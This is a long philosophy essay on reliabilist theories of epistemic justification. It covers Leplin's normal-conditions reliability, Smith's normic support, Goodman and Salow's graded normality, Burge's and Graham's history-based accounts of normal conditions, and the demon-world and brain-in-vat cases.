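Leplin's strict definition was meant to avoid these problems. Let N be the set of all normal situations, and suppose for now that it is the same for every method. If P and Q are each true in every situation in N, then so is "P and Q". The same reasoning works for any number of premises and for anything that follows from them. It doesn't work for high ratios, because two claims can each be true in 99 situations out of 100 but fail in different ones, which leaves only 98 in which both are true.

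The strict definition also has a plausible result for lotteries. A particular ticket can win without anything abnormal happening, so N includes a situation in which it wins. Inferring from the odds that a ticket will lose can therefore produce a false belief in normal conditions, so the belief isn't justified. The lottery paradox doesn't arise, because it requires a justified belief that each ticket will lose.

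But Leplin doesn't have a single set N, because he thinks different methods have different normal conditions. Suppose Norma saw a heron in daylight and heard an owl after dark. Her belief about the heron is true in all the conditions normal for recognising birds by sight, and her belief about the owl is true in all those normal for recognising them by sound. It doesn't follow that both beliefs are true throughout either set. Even if the light was good during the day, traffic noise that night could have misled her about the owl.

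Leplin could reply that conditions are normal for a combined belief when they are normal for every method behind it. This restores closure, but it conflicts with his idea that normal conditions are typical. Suppose someone uses 100 methods that never err in their own normal conditions, and each method's conditions hold 99% of the time, independently of the others. All 100 sets of conditions then hold together only about 37% of the time, so the normal conditions for the combined belief are not typical. Leplin can avoid this conflict by dropping the requirement that normal conditions be typical, but that requirement is what excluded the Ouija board.

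### A blue screen and a late commuter

Christensen's argument works only if whatever is typical happens often. Smith thinks that "normal" also has a sense unrelated to frequency. In his example, a random number determines his computer's background colour whenever he turns it on. One of the million possible numbers makes the background red, and the rest make it blue. Smith turns the computer on and goes into the next room. Bruce, who knows nothing about the random number, walks in, sees a blue screen and believes that it is blue.

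If Smith also believes that the screen is blue, he has only a one in a million chance of being wrong. Bruce's chance is presumably higher, since people occasionally hallucinate or see things in strange lighting. Yet Bruce seems entitled to say that the screen is blue, while Smith ought to say that it is almost certainly blue and then go and look. Smith concludes that Bruce's belief is justified and his own isn't, although his own is more probable.

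Smith explains the difference by asking what would need explaining if each of them were wrong. If Bruce sees blue but the screen is red, something must explain his mistake, such as a hallucination or a coloured lamp. If the random number has made the screen red, no special explanation is needed, because that number was as likely to come up as any other. Smith ranks possible worlds by how normal they are, and says that evidence "normically supports" a claim if the claim is true in all the most normal worlds where the evidence holds. He proposes that nobody is justified in believing a claim without such support, however probable the claim is.

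Something can be normal in this sense without happening often. Suppose roadworks have made Tim late every day for months, but he would always get home by six without them. Smith thinks we can still say that Tim normally gets home by six, because interference from the roadworks explains each late arrival.

Smith's condition is about a person's evidence, not the process that produced a belief, but Leplin could use Smith's notion of normality to separate the encyclopedia from the Ouija board without counting successes. We expect an explanation, such as the swapped digits, when the encyclopedia gives the wrong date, but not when the Ouija board is wrong, because nothing about the board would lead us to expect the truth. The explanation also makes the encyclopedia's error abnormal, even if nobody was careless, so Christensen would be mistaken to say that the encyclopedia sometimes errs in normal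 conditions. Lottery beliefs still fail, since a winning ticket needs no more explanation than a losing one. Littlejohn and Dutant (2020), in *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, see it as an advantage of views like Smith's that they explain why lottery beliefs differ from ordinary beliefs based on perception or testimony.

It is less clear that every mistake about a face has the right kind of explanation. Smith says Bruce can't just have misperceived the screen and that "there has to be more to the story". But if the brain matches faces to memories with some randomness, a few mistakes may be like the red screen. Smith allows that we may discover that some of our ordinary beliefs depend on ruling out things that are merely unlikely. He says we would then be justified only in a qualified version of those beliefs, such as "that's almost certainly her".

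The difference between frequent and explanatory normality also matters for the demon problem. Everyone in Vicki's world is in a vat, so if "normal" means "frequent", vats are normal conditions for sight there and her sight is unreliable. On Smith's explanatory notion, her errors could be like Tim's late arrivals, abnormal even though they happen every day. But this works only if we regard the computer as interfering with her sight, as the roadworks interfere with Tim's journey. Smith deliberately gives only an outline of what makes one course of events the default and another an interference. An opponent could therefore say that the computer is how experiences come about in Vicki's world.

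### The historian's preface

On Smith's ranking of worlds by normality, evidence that supports several claims also supports whatever follows from them together. A conjunction has as much support as its least supported claim. This is convenient for two or three claims, but it has an awkward consequence for an encyclopedia. If a mistake in any one article would be abnormal, the reader's evidence supports the claim that the whole encyclopedia contains no mistakes.

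Smith notices the same difficulty with health. If I can be justified in believing that one apparently healthy person won't soon have a fatal heart attack, then multi-premise closure seems to justify me in believing that no one in an arbitrarily large crowd of such people will. He doesn't find this "clearly disastrous", but such results lead him to stay neutral on whether justification itself obeys multi-premise closure.

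Carter and Goldstein, in *The Normality of Error* (2021), think that it doesn't. They use a version of David Makinson's 1965 puzzle. Alex has written a book about Napoleon containing 999 carefully researched claims. She knows that even the most careful books contain mistakes if they are long enough, so she adds a preface saying that at least one of her claims is false. She seems justified in believing each claim and the preface, but the 1,000 statements can't all be true.

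Carter and Goldstein hold that it would be abnormal for any one of Alex's sources to be wrong, considered alone, but also abnormal for none to be wrong when all of them are considered together. They therefore use several rankings of situations, whereas Smith uses one. Their account suits the encyclopedia well, because it lets a reader justifiably believe any article she looks up and also believe that the encyclopedia contains mistakes somewhere.

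Carter and Goldstein still deny that lottery beliefs are justified. They hold that you are justified in believing something if and only if you don't know that you don't know it. Someone with a lottery ticket knows that she doesn't know it will lose. Alex isn't in that position, because for all she knows, any given claim in her book is something she knows.

This solution can't give Leplin everything he wanted, since it gives up the inference from many justified beliefs to their conjunction. Backes, who classes Leplin's and Smith's theories together as "normalcy views", sees a general dilemma. In his view, theories that equate justification with high probability violate multi-premise closure, while normalcy views count too few beliefs as justified. He responds that more than one property can justify a belief, and that which one does so depends on the environment.

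### Coins and bathroom scales

The theories so far divide conditions into normal and abnormal or compare how normal they are. Goodman and Salow (2017), in *Taking a chance on KK*, also distinguish slightly less normal situations from far less normal ones. They imagine a man who tosses 1,000 fair coins in order until one lands heads. Unless we are sceptics about the future, we can know before he starts that he won't reach the last coin.

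The longer the run of tails, the less normal the situation. On Goodman and Salow's theory, you can justifiably rule out any situation far less normal than another that is compatible with your evidence. One run is far more normal than another if, at every point during the first, there is no substantial chance that it will last as long as the second. Suppose the smallest substantial chance is 1 in 1,024, the chance of ten tails in a row. Then you are justified in believing that the man will toss at most 11 coins, since the chance that he will need a twelfth is 1 in 2,048.

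Goodman and Salow say that you know something if it is true in every situation you can't justifiably rule out and in every situation compatible with your evidence that is at least as normal as the actual one. If the first head comes on the fourth coin, you know in advance that the man will toss no more than 11 coins. If it comes on the twentieth, your belief that he would stop by the eleventh is justified but false, and you know only that he will toss no more than 20. So, as on Leplin's definition, a justified belief can be false when things turn out very abnormally.

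The theory also seems to yield the expected result for lotteries. No ticket's winning is far less normal than another's, so you can't rule out a win for any particular ticket. But suppose the man always tosses the first 11 coins and someone sells 2,048 lottery tickets, one for each possible sequence of heads and tails. The ticket for 11 tails wins if and only if the man goes on to toss the twelfth coin. If you are justified in believing that he won't, you ought to be justified in believing that this ticket will lose. Your justification seems to depend on whether we sort the situations by the length of the run or by the exact sequence of tosses. On Smith's view, you would presumably be justified in neither belief, since 11 tails in a row needs no more explanation than any other sequence.

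Goodman and Salow also define justified belief and knowledge by truth throughout a set of situations, so both carry over from individual claims to their conjunction. They admit that this leads to strange results. With a million rows of coins, for example, we should expect about 488 rows to go beyond the eleventh coin. In the most natural model, you know in advance of each of the other rows that it will stop by then, and so you know that they all will. Yet before anyone tosses a coin, the chance that they all will is less than one in 10^200.

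In a later paper, *Knowledge from Probability* (2021), Goodman and Salow connect normality more closely with probability by defining how normal a situation is by how probable it is. Their theory predicts that people believe only highly probable things. Christensen said that Leplin's definition would turn out to be statistical. Goodman and Salow show that one can accept a statistical notion of normality and still define belief by truth in every situation in a set.

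We can apply a simplified version of their idea to the 100 claims from the encyclopedia. Suppose we count situations as normal, starting with the most probable, until their total probability is at least 95%. Anything true in all of them is then at least 95% probable, and so is anything that follows from it. The chance that no claim is wrong is about 37%. Situations with at most two false claims have a total probability of about 92%, so we also have to include those with three, which brings the total to about 98%. The reader can therefore believe that at most three of the claims are wrong. But any of the 100 could be among the three, so she can't believe any particular claim.

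She could believe that claim if she considered it alone, since the situations in which it is true already have a 99% chance. But each claim would then have its own set of normal situations and, as with the owl and the heron, the conjunction might not be true throughout any of those sets.

Distinguishing degrees of normality works best for measurements. *Epistemology Normalized* (Goodman and Salow 2022) describes a man, Bjorn, who steps on a cheap bathroom scale that reads 175.4 pounds. No such scale is perfectly accurate, so a definition that forbids all errors in normal conditions would prevent him from learning his exact weight. But he can still learn that it lies within some range around 175.4, because a large error would be far less normal than a small one. Leplin could say the same about methods that are nearly always slightly wrong. This doesn't help with the familiar face, because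 the woman 30 feet away either is the acquaintance or isn't, so the belief can't be weakened to a range.

### High ratios in normal conditions

On Beddor and Pavese's 2020 theory, knowledge requires being right in all situations at least as normal as the actual one. This explains why people can't know from the odds alone that their lottery tickets will lose, because a draw in which a ticket wins is as normal as one in which it loses. But the encyclopedia is a problem for this theory, as it is for Leplin's. If the editors sometimes miss mistakes in normal conditions, then for any correct article there is presumably an equally normal situation in which it is wrong and the reader believes it anyway. She would then gain no knowledge even from the correct articles. To avoid this, Beddor and Pavese need a notion of normality like Smith's, on which the mistakes are abnormal however careful the editors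 were.

Beddor and Pavese's account of skill in *Modal Virtue Epistemology* suggests a different solution for theories of justification. They compare a justified false belief to a competent archer's shot that a gust of wind blows off target. The shot was skilful although it missed. They count a performance as skilful if attempts like it would succeed in a high enough proportion of relevantly close situations. The required proportion depends on how hard the task is, and 8% may be enough for hitting a home run in baseball. If justification is like skill, it shouldn't require a method that never fails.

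A reliabilist can combine this with Beddor's suggestion that each process has its own normal conditions, and require only a high ratio of true beliefs in those conditions. Believing the encyclopedia and recognising faces easily pass this test, while believing a Ouija board fails it, whatever the board's users presuppose.

This kind of reliabilism also keeps what Leplin's theory could offer against the demon problem. If vats are abnormal for sight, Vicki's way of looking is as accurate in normal conditions as Norma's, which is enough to justify her belief about the duck. The argument doesn't require that her way of looking never produce a false belief in those conditions. Leplin's stricter definition does protect the inference from many beliefs to their conjunction, and it excludes lottery beliefs. A reliabilist who uses ratios must either give up that inference or accept Goldman's result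 that a probably false conjunction can be justified, and also needs another reason to deny that lottery beliefs are justified. Since the demon problem is about single beliefs such as Vicki's, these drawbacks seem more acceptable than a definition on which no one is justified in believing an encyclopedia.

### Asparagus, a wife and a new student

To measure a method's record in normal conditions, we have to know which method someone is using. Leplin hoped to settle this by counting only methods that people use intentionally. In a case Christensen discusses, Sam believes he should peel asparagus before cooking it because he read this in a tattered white copy of *Mastering the Art of French Cooking*. We could describe his method as trusting a book, a cookbook, a tattered white cookbook, *Mastering the Art of French Cooking*, or the copy of it he bought at a yard sale. These methods may differ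 greatly in reliability.

Sam needn't have been aware of choosing any of them. Under Leplin's test, we ask what he would do if circumstances changed. He wouldn't believe just any book or cookbook, even a tattered white one, so the first three descriptions are too broad. He would believe a different copy of *Mastering the Art of French Cooking*, so the description that mentions the yard sale is too narrow. The remaining description is trusting *Mastering the Art of French Cooking*. Christensen agrees that this is the right answer and that the test identifies what is actually going on in Sam's mind.

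The test does less well with Christensen's own ability to recognise people. He can tell at once that his wife is in the room, and he is hardly ever wrong. Early in the semester he also identifies students by their faces, but he sometimes gets them wrong, especially the men. If a new student stood in his wife's place, he would still form a belief from the person's face, so the test suggests that he uses one broad method in both cases, identifying people by their faces. His mistakes about students then count against his belief that his wife is in the room, even though that belief seems as well justified as a belief could be.

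Leplin might accept this result, arguing that someone just as willing to identify people he hardly knows is careless, and is right about his wife only by luck. Christensen replies that when he recognises his wife, he is responding to the features of her face that make him so accurate. His carelessness about students doesn't change that. But it is hard to say where one method stops and another begins, because the people he knows range from his wife through old students to those he met last week, with no sharp break. Each new student becomes more familiar as the semester goes on.

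The same problem arises even when two methods are obviously different. Someone might be willing to consult either the *Encyclopedia Britannica* or a Ouija board. If she had been given the board instead of the encyclopedia, she would have believed it. But when she reads the encyclopedia, she isn't using the method of consulting the encyclopedia or a Ouija board. Christensen adds that Leplin offers the test only as evidence of what people intentionally do, and that nobody is likely to adopt such a combined method intentionally. A fuller account of intentional use might therefore distinguish the two methods, but he doubts that we can yet tell whether it would solve the generality problem.

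The test may also fail to exclude the hunches of BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman. If he had a hunch about someone other than the President, he would presumably believe it too, so by this test he is using the method of trusting his hunches.

The strict definition of reliability makes it even more important to describe methods correctly. In good light and without disguises, Christensen may never mistake anyone for his wife, so a method confined to her face could meet Leplin's standard, but a method that covers every face can't, because a single mistake about a new student in normal conditions makes it unreliable. Leplin therefore needs a narrow description of the method here, but his test seems to give a broad one.

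## A heart beating in a dish: normal conditions fixed by history

A reliabilist who requires only a high ratio of true beliefs in normal conditions must say which conditions are normal. Leplin's typical conditions may include vats in Vicki's world, and Smith only outlines his alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which groups Leplin's theory with Peter Graham's, the notion of normal conditions still needs work.

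Graham and Tyler Burge both use history to determine which conditions are normal. For Burge, the normal conditions for a perceptual state are those in which states of that type acquired their content, that is, came to represent what they do. For Graham, the normal conditions for a capacity are those in which it acquired its function. Both usually write "warrant" instead of "justification", which can suggest an argument the believer is able to give, but they are asking the same question about Vicki as everyone else.

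### A round ball and a nervous rabbit

*Entitlement* (2020) refines a theory that Burge first published in 2003. He keeps the word "justification" for warrant that comes from reasons, and calls warrant without reasons "entitlement". A small child who sees that a ball is round can't offer a reason for believing it. She can't even think that she saw it, because she can't yet think about her own seeing. Burge holds that she still knows the ball is round, so perceptual beliefs can have warrant without reasons.

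Burge thinks that a belief formed in an unreliable way can't be knowledge. *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement* presents his theory as a way to avoid both extreme internalism and extreme reliabilism.

Burge determines where a perceptual state has to be reliable by asking how it came to represent anything. On his view, which he calls perceptual anti-individualism, a state of Norma's visual system represents roundness because, over the course of evolution and learning, round things regularly caused states of that type, and those states helped creatures deal with round things. The normal conditions are the ones in which this happened. A perceptual state that forms in the usual way helps to justify a belief, whatever the perceiver's present circumstances, if and only if states of its type are reliably accurate in those normal conditions.

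As Graham points out, such conditions hold in only part of the actual world, since most of the universe is nothing like the places where human sight developed. They also hold in merely possible worlds that contain very similar places. So this theory differs from actual-world reliabilism even when the two give the same verdict.

A perceptual state can be unreliable even in its normal conditions. Burge's example is a rabbit that perceives danger. It might bolt a hundred times, ninety-five of them because of rustling leaves. The false alarms use a little energy, while ignoring one fox would get the rabbit killed, so evolution can favour a system that is nearly always wrong. On Burge's theory, such a system doesn't justify a belief that there is danger, even when a fox is there.

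A reliable state can also be wrong in normal conditions. Graham (2019), in *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?*, mentions the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. The visual system trades some accuracy for speed, and it makes this mistake even when it works properly in normal light. The illusion would make sight fail Leplin's definition, which forbids all errors in normal conditions, but not Burge's, which requires only reliable accuracy.

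Burge thinks a reliable process justifies beliefs only if its connection with the truth comes from how the capacity works, and not from the help of benevolent angels. This excludes Otto's wishful thinking, which succeeds only because a demon intervenes. Burge judges BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman, more favorably. He thinks that if clairvoyance were a natural capacity with a causal mechanism, and Norman had no reason to doubt that he had it, Norman would be in much the same position as a child who trusts her eyes. Burge suspects that readers judge Norman harshly because they know that there is no such capacity.

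### Blood, noise and crystals of clay

Graham's theory depends on an account of what it is for something to have a function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a rhythmic noise, but only pumping blood is its function. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright noticed that "to pump blood" answers three questions equally well: what the function of the heart is, why we have hearts, and why hearts beat. He concluded that stating a function is a way of explaining why something exists. His definition was roughly this:

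A function of X is F if and only if X exists because X does F.

We have hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a noise. But a badly malformed heart can't pump blood, so it can't exist because it does. It still has the function of pumping blood, which is why we call it defective. Graham repairs the definition by bringing in earlier hearts:

A function of this X is F if and only if this X exists partly because past Xs did F.

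The malformed heart meets this condition because its owner's ancestors survived and had children thanks to working hearts. This is an etiological function, one that depends on the past effects that explain why a thing exists or persists.

The definition still covers too much. In *Warrant, functions, history* (2014), Graham uses an example that Mark Bedau borrowed from Richard Dawkins. Certain clay crystals build up layers of sediment in a stream. The layers copy the crystals' pattern, becoming new crystals, and form a dam that stops the stream from washing the clay away. The crystals exist because earlier crystals like them built dams, yet building dams isn't what they are for. Graham therefore adds that the effect must benefit the system that contains the item, and that this benefit must help to explain why the item is there. Pumping blood can meet this condition because it is good for the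 animal, but building dams can't, because nothing is good or bad for a lump of clay.

The definition requires a beneficial effect to keep its cause in existence, but allows any mechanism for this. Natural selection is the familiar one. If green beetles leave more offspring than brown ones because birds overlook them, camouflage becomes a function of the beetles' colour. Selection also happens within a single life, when the body keeps the antibodies that work or an animal repeats an action that got it food. A third mechanism, on Graham's view, is the way living things maintain themselves. Your heart keeps your body alive, and your body replaces and repairs the heart's cells. Your heart therefore exists today partly because of what it did last year, and this would be true even if you had no ancestors.

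Graham's *Epistemic Entitlement* (2012) applies this to beliefs. A belief-forming process has the function of forming true beliefs reliably if and only if doing so partly explains why the process persists. Sight is a plausible example. Animals that saw the distance to a ledge correctly were less likely to fall off it, and so more likely to survive and pass on their eyesight.

Burge doesn't think biology can supply the function that matters here. He argues that biological functions are practical, and that a false belief can be useful, as the rabbit's alarm shows. But even a useful false belief has failed in one respect. He infers that beliefs have a separate function, that of being true, which doesn't come from natural selection. Graham can agree that truth and usefulness don't always go together. He needs to claim only that human sight was useful in large part because it was accurate. That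 is a claim about our evolutionary history, and it could turn out to be false of some kinds of perception.

Once a capacity has a function, its history also determines what counts as working properly. It works properly when it works as it did while acquiring the function, and its normal conditions are the ones in which it acquired it. Some functions need only occasional success. At most one of millions of sperm fertilises the egg, whereas a heart has to pump nearly all the time. Graham includes reliability in the function itself when a high rate of success helped keep the capacity in existence.

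### Zia leaves home

So far it has made little difference how Vicki came to be in a vat. On these theories it matters a great deal. Graham describes her as no longer in normal conditions, so let the computers have taken over her world a few generations ago, from people who walked around real parks. Burge holds that people born into vats can still be entitled to their perceptual beliefs if their perceptual systems evolved in ordinary surroundings, or if whoever runs the vats copied the stimuli from ordinary surroundings. (Brains without any such past are a harder case.)

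If careful looking had a truth ratio of 0.95 in the conditions that shaped human sight, that figure counts for both Norma and Vicki, even though Vicki scores 0 in the vat. Vats are now everywhere in her world, but this doesn't change the figure, which depends on the conditions in which her ancestors' eyes evolved.

Burge's and Graham's theories apply the same standard whoever is speaking. If Vicki calls her own beliefs justified, her claim and ours both concern the conditions in which her kind of sight developed, not "our world". So she speaks truly, which she didn't on Sosa's theory.

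Zia, the alien who senses distant rivers by clairvoyance waves, is as justified in her beliefs as Norma while she is at home. Suppose kidnappers take her to a place without these waves and artificially give her the same feelings. She feels that there is a river behind the next hill and believes it, but there isn't one. Her capacity developed where the waves exist, so her belief is still justified. Neither of Sosa's two senses of "justified" gave this result.

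The standard can change over time. Burge allows that a perceptual system that spends long enough in new surroundings may acquire new contents, and he also counts the conditions that sustain a content as normal conditions. He doesn't say how long this takes.

Graham may also have to accept that wishful thinking can produce justified beliefs, a verdict many people dislike. Suppose a demon has made wishes come true in Otto's world for thousands of generations, and people there still believe what they wish because such beliefs were nearly always true and kept their ancestors alive. Wishful thinking then seems to have the function of reliably forming true beliefs, and Otto's belief that his sister's letter is coming seems justified. Burge's ban on angels would prevent this result. Graham is unlikely to adopt the ban, since he has argued that a benevolent creator's arrangements needn't stop our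 own beliefs from being justified. He could say that such a long history makes Otto's wishing more like perception, but then Goldman's first reaction to Otto would be wrong in at least some versions of the story.

### Scottish banknotes in New Jersey

These theories give the verdict that most philosophers want about Vicki. But Goldman demanded in 1979 that a theory also explain why a belief is justified, and Graham thinks that reliabilists who appeal to special circumstances have done too little to explain this. Justification is supposed to help people reach the truth. Vicki's sight doesn't help her reach it, so why should its success in her ancestors' parks help justify her beliefs now? Burge had already raised this difficulty against his own view in 2003.

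One answer is that Vicki's sight justifies her beliefs in the vat because it would be reliable if she were in normal conditions. Graham says he has often heard this answer in conversation, and he also finds it in the work of Sosa and Mikkel Gerken. He replies with a comparison to money. He has some Scottish banknotes left over from a trip to Glasgow, where they would buy a coffee. Cafés in New Jersey, where he is, won't take them, and the fact that they would buy coffee in Glasgow doesn't give them value in New Jersey. Similarly, notes in a currency that no longer exists, and that no collector wants, are worth nothing, even though a time traveller could buy lunch with them.

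Burge's own answer has more steps:

1. Justification has to be a good route to truth, so a perceptual state can justify beliefs only if it is reliable.
2. No perceptual state is reliable in all possible conditions.
3. The reliability that matters can't be accidental. It has to be connected with what makes the state the kind of state it is.
4. Only reliability in the conditions that gave the state its content is connected with it in this way.

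Burge concludes that the state's performance anywhere else is irrelevant, and so that someone moved into a vat without noticing keeps her justification.

Graham agrees that the reliability can't be accidental and must be reliability in normal conditions. He rejects the claim that only the history of a state's content can provide it, because he thinks the history of a capacity's function can too. His main complaint is that the conclusion doesn't follow, which he calls a "complete non-sequitur". He imagines two people whom Burge might be trying to convince. One is an internalist, who says the vat case proves that reliability has nothing to do with justification. Burge has a good reply, which is that the case shows only that a process needn't be reliable everywhere. The other is a reliabilist, who agrees that a process must be reliable in normal conditions but adds that the believer must actually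 be in them. Graham calls this view bounded reliabilism, and nothing in the four steps rules it out.

In the 2019 paper, Graham reconstructs a better argument from Burge's text. Everyone agrees that a justified belief can be false because of some oddity in the surroundings, such as a distorting mirror. A vat is an oddity that affects every belief, and there is no principled line between a few such errors and many, so beliefs remain justified in the vat.

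A bounded reliabilist can resist this at two points. First, the examples that everyone accepts may all be like the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a good system makes a mistake in the conditions it developed for, and such examples don't show that justification survives a distorting mirror. Second, even if justification survives one mirror, it may not survive a world full of them. The two cases can differ even if we can't say how many mirrors are too many, just as a bald man differs from one with a full head of hair even though we can't say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald.

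Burge also points out that people can wander into places where illusions are common, as the walker in the country of mirages did, and he says they don't lose their justification merely by doing so. Graham objects that this assumes what Burge has to explain. Graham is right that the point fails as an explanation, but it still reveals a drawback of bounded reliabilism. On that view, a careful walker's beliefs become unjustified when she crosses a border she can't see, and justified again when she walks back.

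### A vase packed in foam

Another answer tries to avoid normal conditions. Baysan (2017), in *A New Response to the New Evil Demon Problem*, argues that simple reliabilism needs no changes because reliability is a disposition, like fragility, and something can have a disposition without ever showing it. In an example Baysan takes from David Lewis, a sorcerer guards a fragile vase and casts a spell on it whenever somebody strikes it, so it never breaks, but it is still fragile. Baysan adds the case of Lily, a reliable person who always means to tell the truth but lies every time she speaks because a villain controls her mind. In the same way, Vicki's sight could be disposed to produce true beliefs even though the computer prevents it from ever producing one. Her beliefs would then come from a reliable process.

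Madison (2021), in *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon*, grants that a vase wrapped in packing material is fragile even though it can't break while wrapped, but he thinks this is because it could break in other circumstances. If God promised never to let the vase break, so that it broke in no possible world, Madison thinks it would stop being fragile. He then imagines a demon who exists in every world where his victims do and necessarily deceives them. The victims' ways of forming beliefs couldn't possibly produce truths, so those methods wouldn't have even a disposition to be reliable, yet the victims would seem as justified as before.

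This shows at most that Baysan's answer doesn't cover every imaginable victim. Baysan stipulates that the sorcerer and the villain might not have interfered. Vicki's computer might not have interfered either, since someone could have switched it off, so Madison has to replace the usual case with a much stranger one.

Madison's other objection is more serious. A vase stays fragile when it is packed, because its fragility depends on what it is made of. But the reliability of a way of forming beliefs depends partly on where the believer is. Two people who are exactly alike inside can differ in how reliably they form beliefs, because one lives among mirages. Baysan seems to recognise this, since he says that a reliable process produces mostly true beliefs "in the right circumstances". Madison argues that this phrase introduces a special set of circumstances, presumably ones without demons. Baysan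 would then be relying on the kind of modification that he says reliabilists can do without.

Baysan does hold the view that Madison attacks. He writes that reliabilism can accommodate Vicki "without any further qualification", and he calls other reliabilists' changes redundant. But he and Madison define simple reliabilism slightly differently. Madison's definition includes the claim that a process's performance in a world determines how reliable it is there. Baysan says only that a justified belief comes from a reliable process, and his main point is that performance and reliability can differ. He can therefore reject Madison's definition, but he still has to say which circumstances are right. Otherwise, someone could defend wishful thinking as a reliable process whose right circumstances are those in Otto's world.

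It may help to compare sight with a key instead of a vase. If a locksmith changes the lock on Norma's front door, her old key loses the power to open it, although the key itself hasn't changed. So some dispositions depend on the surroundings. Yet her key still differs from a badly cut one, and we explain the difference by mentioning the lock her key was made for.

### Working properly and getting nowhere

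Graham's answer to the challenge relies on a similar difference. A surgeon might take out a patient's heart to treat the tissue around it, put it in a sterile dish and stimulate it with wires so that it beats exactly as it should. The heart pumps no blood, so it isn't fulfilling its function, but there is nothing wrong with it. Similarly, a car on a mechanic's lift can't take you anywhere, although its engine, brakes and steering may all be working properly. Graham thinks Vicki's sight is also working properly, even though it isn't fulfilling its function.

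Graham concludes that justification comes in grades. A perceptual belief has the first grade if a properly working perceptual system produced it and one of that system's functions is to form true beliefs reliably. It has the second grade if the believer is also in normal conditions. A belief with the second grade is very likely to be true, though it can still be false. He also sketches higher grades, for beliefs that are true because the system worked properly and for beliefs that couldn't easily have been false, but only the first two grades matter for his answer.

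| Believer | First grade | Second grade |
|---|---|---|
| Norma, Zia at home | yes | yes |
| Vicki, Zia in a vat | yes | no |
| Carl, Walter, Truetemp | no | no |

Carl believes in the crane out of hope, and hope presumably didn't survive in our species by giving people true beliefs about birds, so he doesn't have the first grade. Walter's belief about the duck in the bandstand came from technicians, not from his eyes. So Graham can rank Vicki above Walter.

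Truetemp's case tests the theory because the surgeon built the thermometer to be right about the temperature. Graham answers that a person must acquire a capacity in a way that gives it a function for them, and having a surgeon attach a device doesn't do that. But this answer might fail if Truetemp kept relying on the device for years because it was right and saved him from frostbite. Learning by trial and error seems able to give the device a function for him.

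Why should the first grade count as a grade of justification, when the car on the lift isn't giving anyone even a little transport? Graham offers four reasons, and says that they go from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Working properly is part of the route by which perception reaches the truth.
2. It is no accidental part, because it helps to explain why perception reaches the truth when it does.
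3. What counts as working properly depends on past success. If this way of working hadn't reliably produced true beliefs in the conditions where the system developed, it wouldn't be the proper way.
4. A system with a function is subject to norms, which are standards for how well it is doing. Working properly is one of them. When the function is to form true beliefs reliably, Vicki's sight meets a standard that we can understand only in terms of true belief.

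A norm of this kind needn't guide anybody. A heart meets it by beating as it should, without representing any rule. Graham thinks his third reason goes beyond the reply that Vicki's sight would succeed elsewhere, such as in a park. On his view, past success made her present way of seeing the proper one, and this remains true while she is in the vat.

### What a denier can still reject

Reliabilists such as Lyons, who deny that Vicki is justified, can accept this account's claims that sight has a function, that Vicki's is working properly, and that she meets a norm Walter doesn't. They need only deny that meeting this norm makes a belief justified.

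Graham's own starting point gives deniers some support. He introduces justification as a property that provides a good route to true belief and knowledge, then describes the first grade as only the first half of the journey. Since the first grade alone doesn't complete the route, a denier can say that the second grade is justification and the first is one of its ingredients.

The reasons based on what proper working is don't clearly close this gap, and Graham's banknotes show why. His Scottish notes are genuine because a particular bank issued them as money. A forger's copies lack that history, even if nobody can tell them apart from the real notes. A genuine note meets a standard that we can understand only in terms of buying things, but it still won't buy coffee in New Jersey. Graham could answer that genuine notes are better than forgeries wherever they are, and that justification is like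 being genuine, though a denier will say that justification is like being able to buy something.

Madison raises a related problem for Baysan. If a person's beliefs can all be justified and all be false, it is unclear why justification is so good. The same question arises for Graham's first grade. The surgeon is glad the heart in the dish is beating properly, but she is going to put it back in the patient. If the patient had died on the table and nobody else could use the heart, its perfect rhythm would be worth very little. Vicki isn't going back to a park. If we value the way her sight works only because it would serve her well there, we are back to the answer Graham rejected.

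Graham can reply that something may meet a standard without being useful, as a heart does when it beats perfectly for a dead patient. This is true, and it supports the claim that the first grade is a real standard. Whether to call it justification depends on what we want the word for. Someone who wants a property that makes beliefs likely to be true where the believer is should side with Lyons. In 1979, Goldman aimed to describe the standards by which people ordinarily call beliefs justified. If those standards place Vicki's belief about the heron above Carl's hopeful belief about the crane, as they seem to, then they must include more than the second grade, because neither belief has it.

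## Brains that were never outside the vat

Vicki's belief that there is a duck on the pond has Graham's first grade of justification only because her ancestors walked around real parks. Philosophers who use her case against reliabilism rarely mention her ancestors. Internalists consider them irrelevant, because Vicki's mind could be just as it is without them. But on theories that use history to determine normal conditions, whether she is justified can depend on her ancestors. We can therefore test these theories by keeping the experiences the same and changing the history.

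### Captured last night

Rosa lived among real ducks for thirty years, until kidnappers put her brain in a vat last night. This morning the computer gives her the experience that Norma is having in the park, and she believes there is a duck in front of her. The normal conditions for her sight are ordinary ones, whether we judge by her ancestors' lives or her own. Burge and Graham therefore count her belief as justified, and internalists agree.

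Altschul (2011), in *Reliabilism and Brains in Vats*, argues that even simple reliabilism leads to this verdict. If a process is reliable when most of the beliefs it has produced are true, then Rosa's sight is reliable this morning, after thirty years of success. A hologram that fooled Norma once wouldn't make her sight unreliable, and Altschul thinks a moment in a vat wouldn't either.

But this answer may not work for long. Suppose Rosa forms the same number of perceptual beliefs every year, and 95% of those from the 30 years before her capture were true, but none are true afterwards. After t years in the vat, her truth ratio is (0.95 × 30)/(30 + t). It falls below 0.9 after 20 months and below 0.5 after 27 years. Rosa would notice nothing on either date, and it would be odd if her beliefs suddenly became unjustified. Altschul replies that by then her beliefs may no longer be about ducks.

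### Two metals called "gold"

This reply relies on content externalism, the view that what people's thoughts are about depends partly on their surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two speakers whose brains match. One grew up where people use "gold" for the metal whose atoms have 79 protons, and the other where people use the word for a different metal that looks the same. If both point at a lump of the second metal and say "That is gold", the first speaker is wrong and the second is right, because they mean different things by "gold" despite their matching brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* describes how Hilary Putnam used content externalism in 1981 to attack a sceptical argument about brains in vats.

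Majors and Sawyer, in *The epistemological argument for content externalism* (2005), combined this view with reliabilism. On their theory, home-world reliabilism, a belief is justified only if the processes that produced it are reliable in the believer's home world, the set of environments that determine what her thoughts are about. Rosa learned to think about ducks in real parks, so her home world contains real parks, and her failures in the vat don't count against the reliability of her sight.

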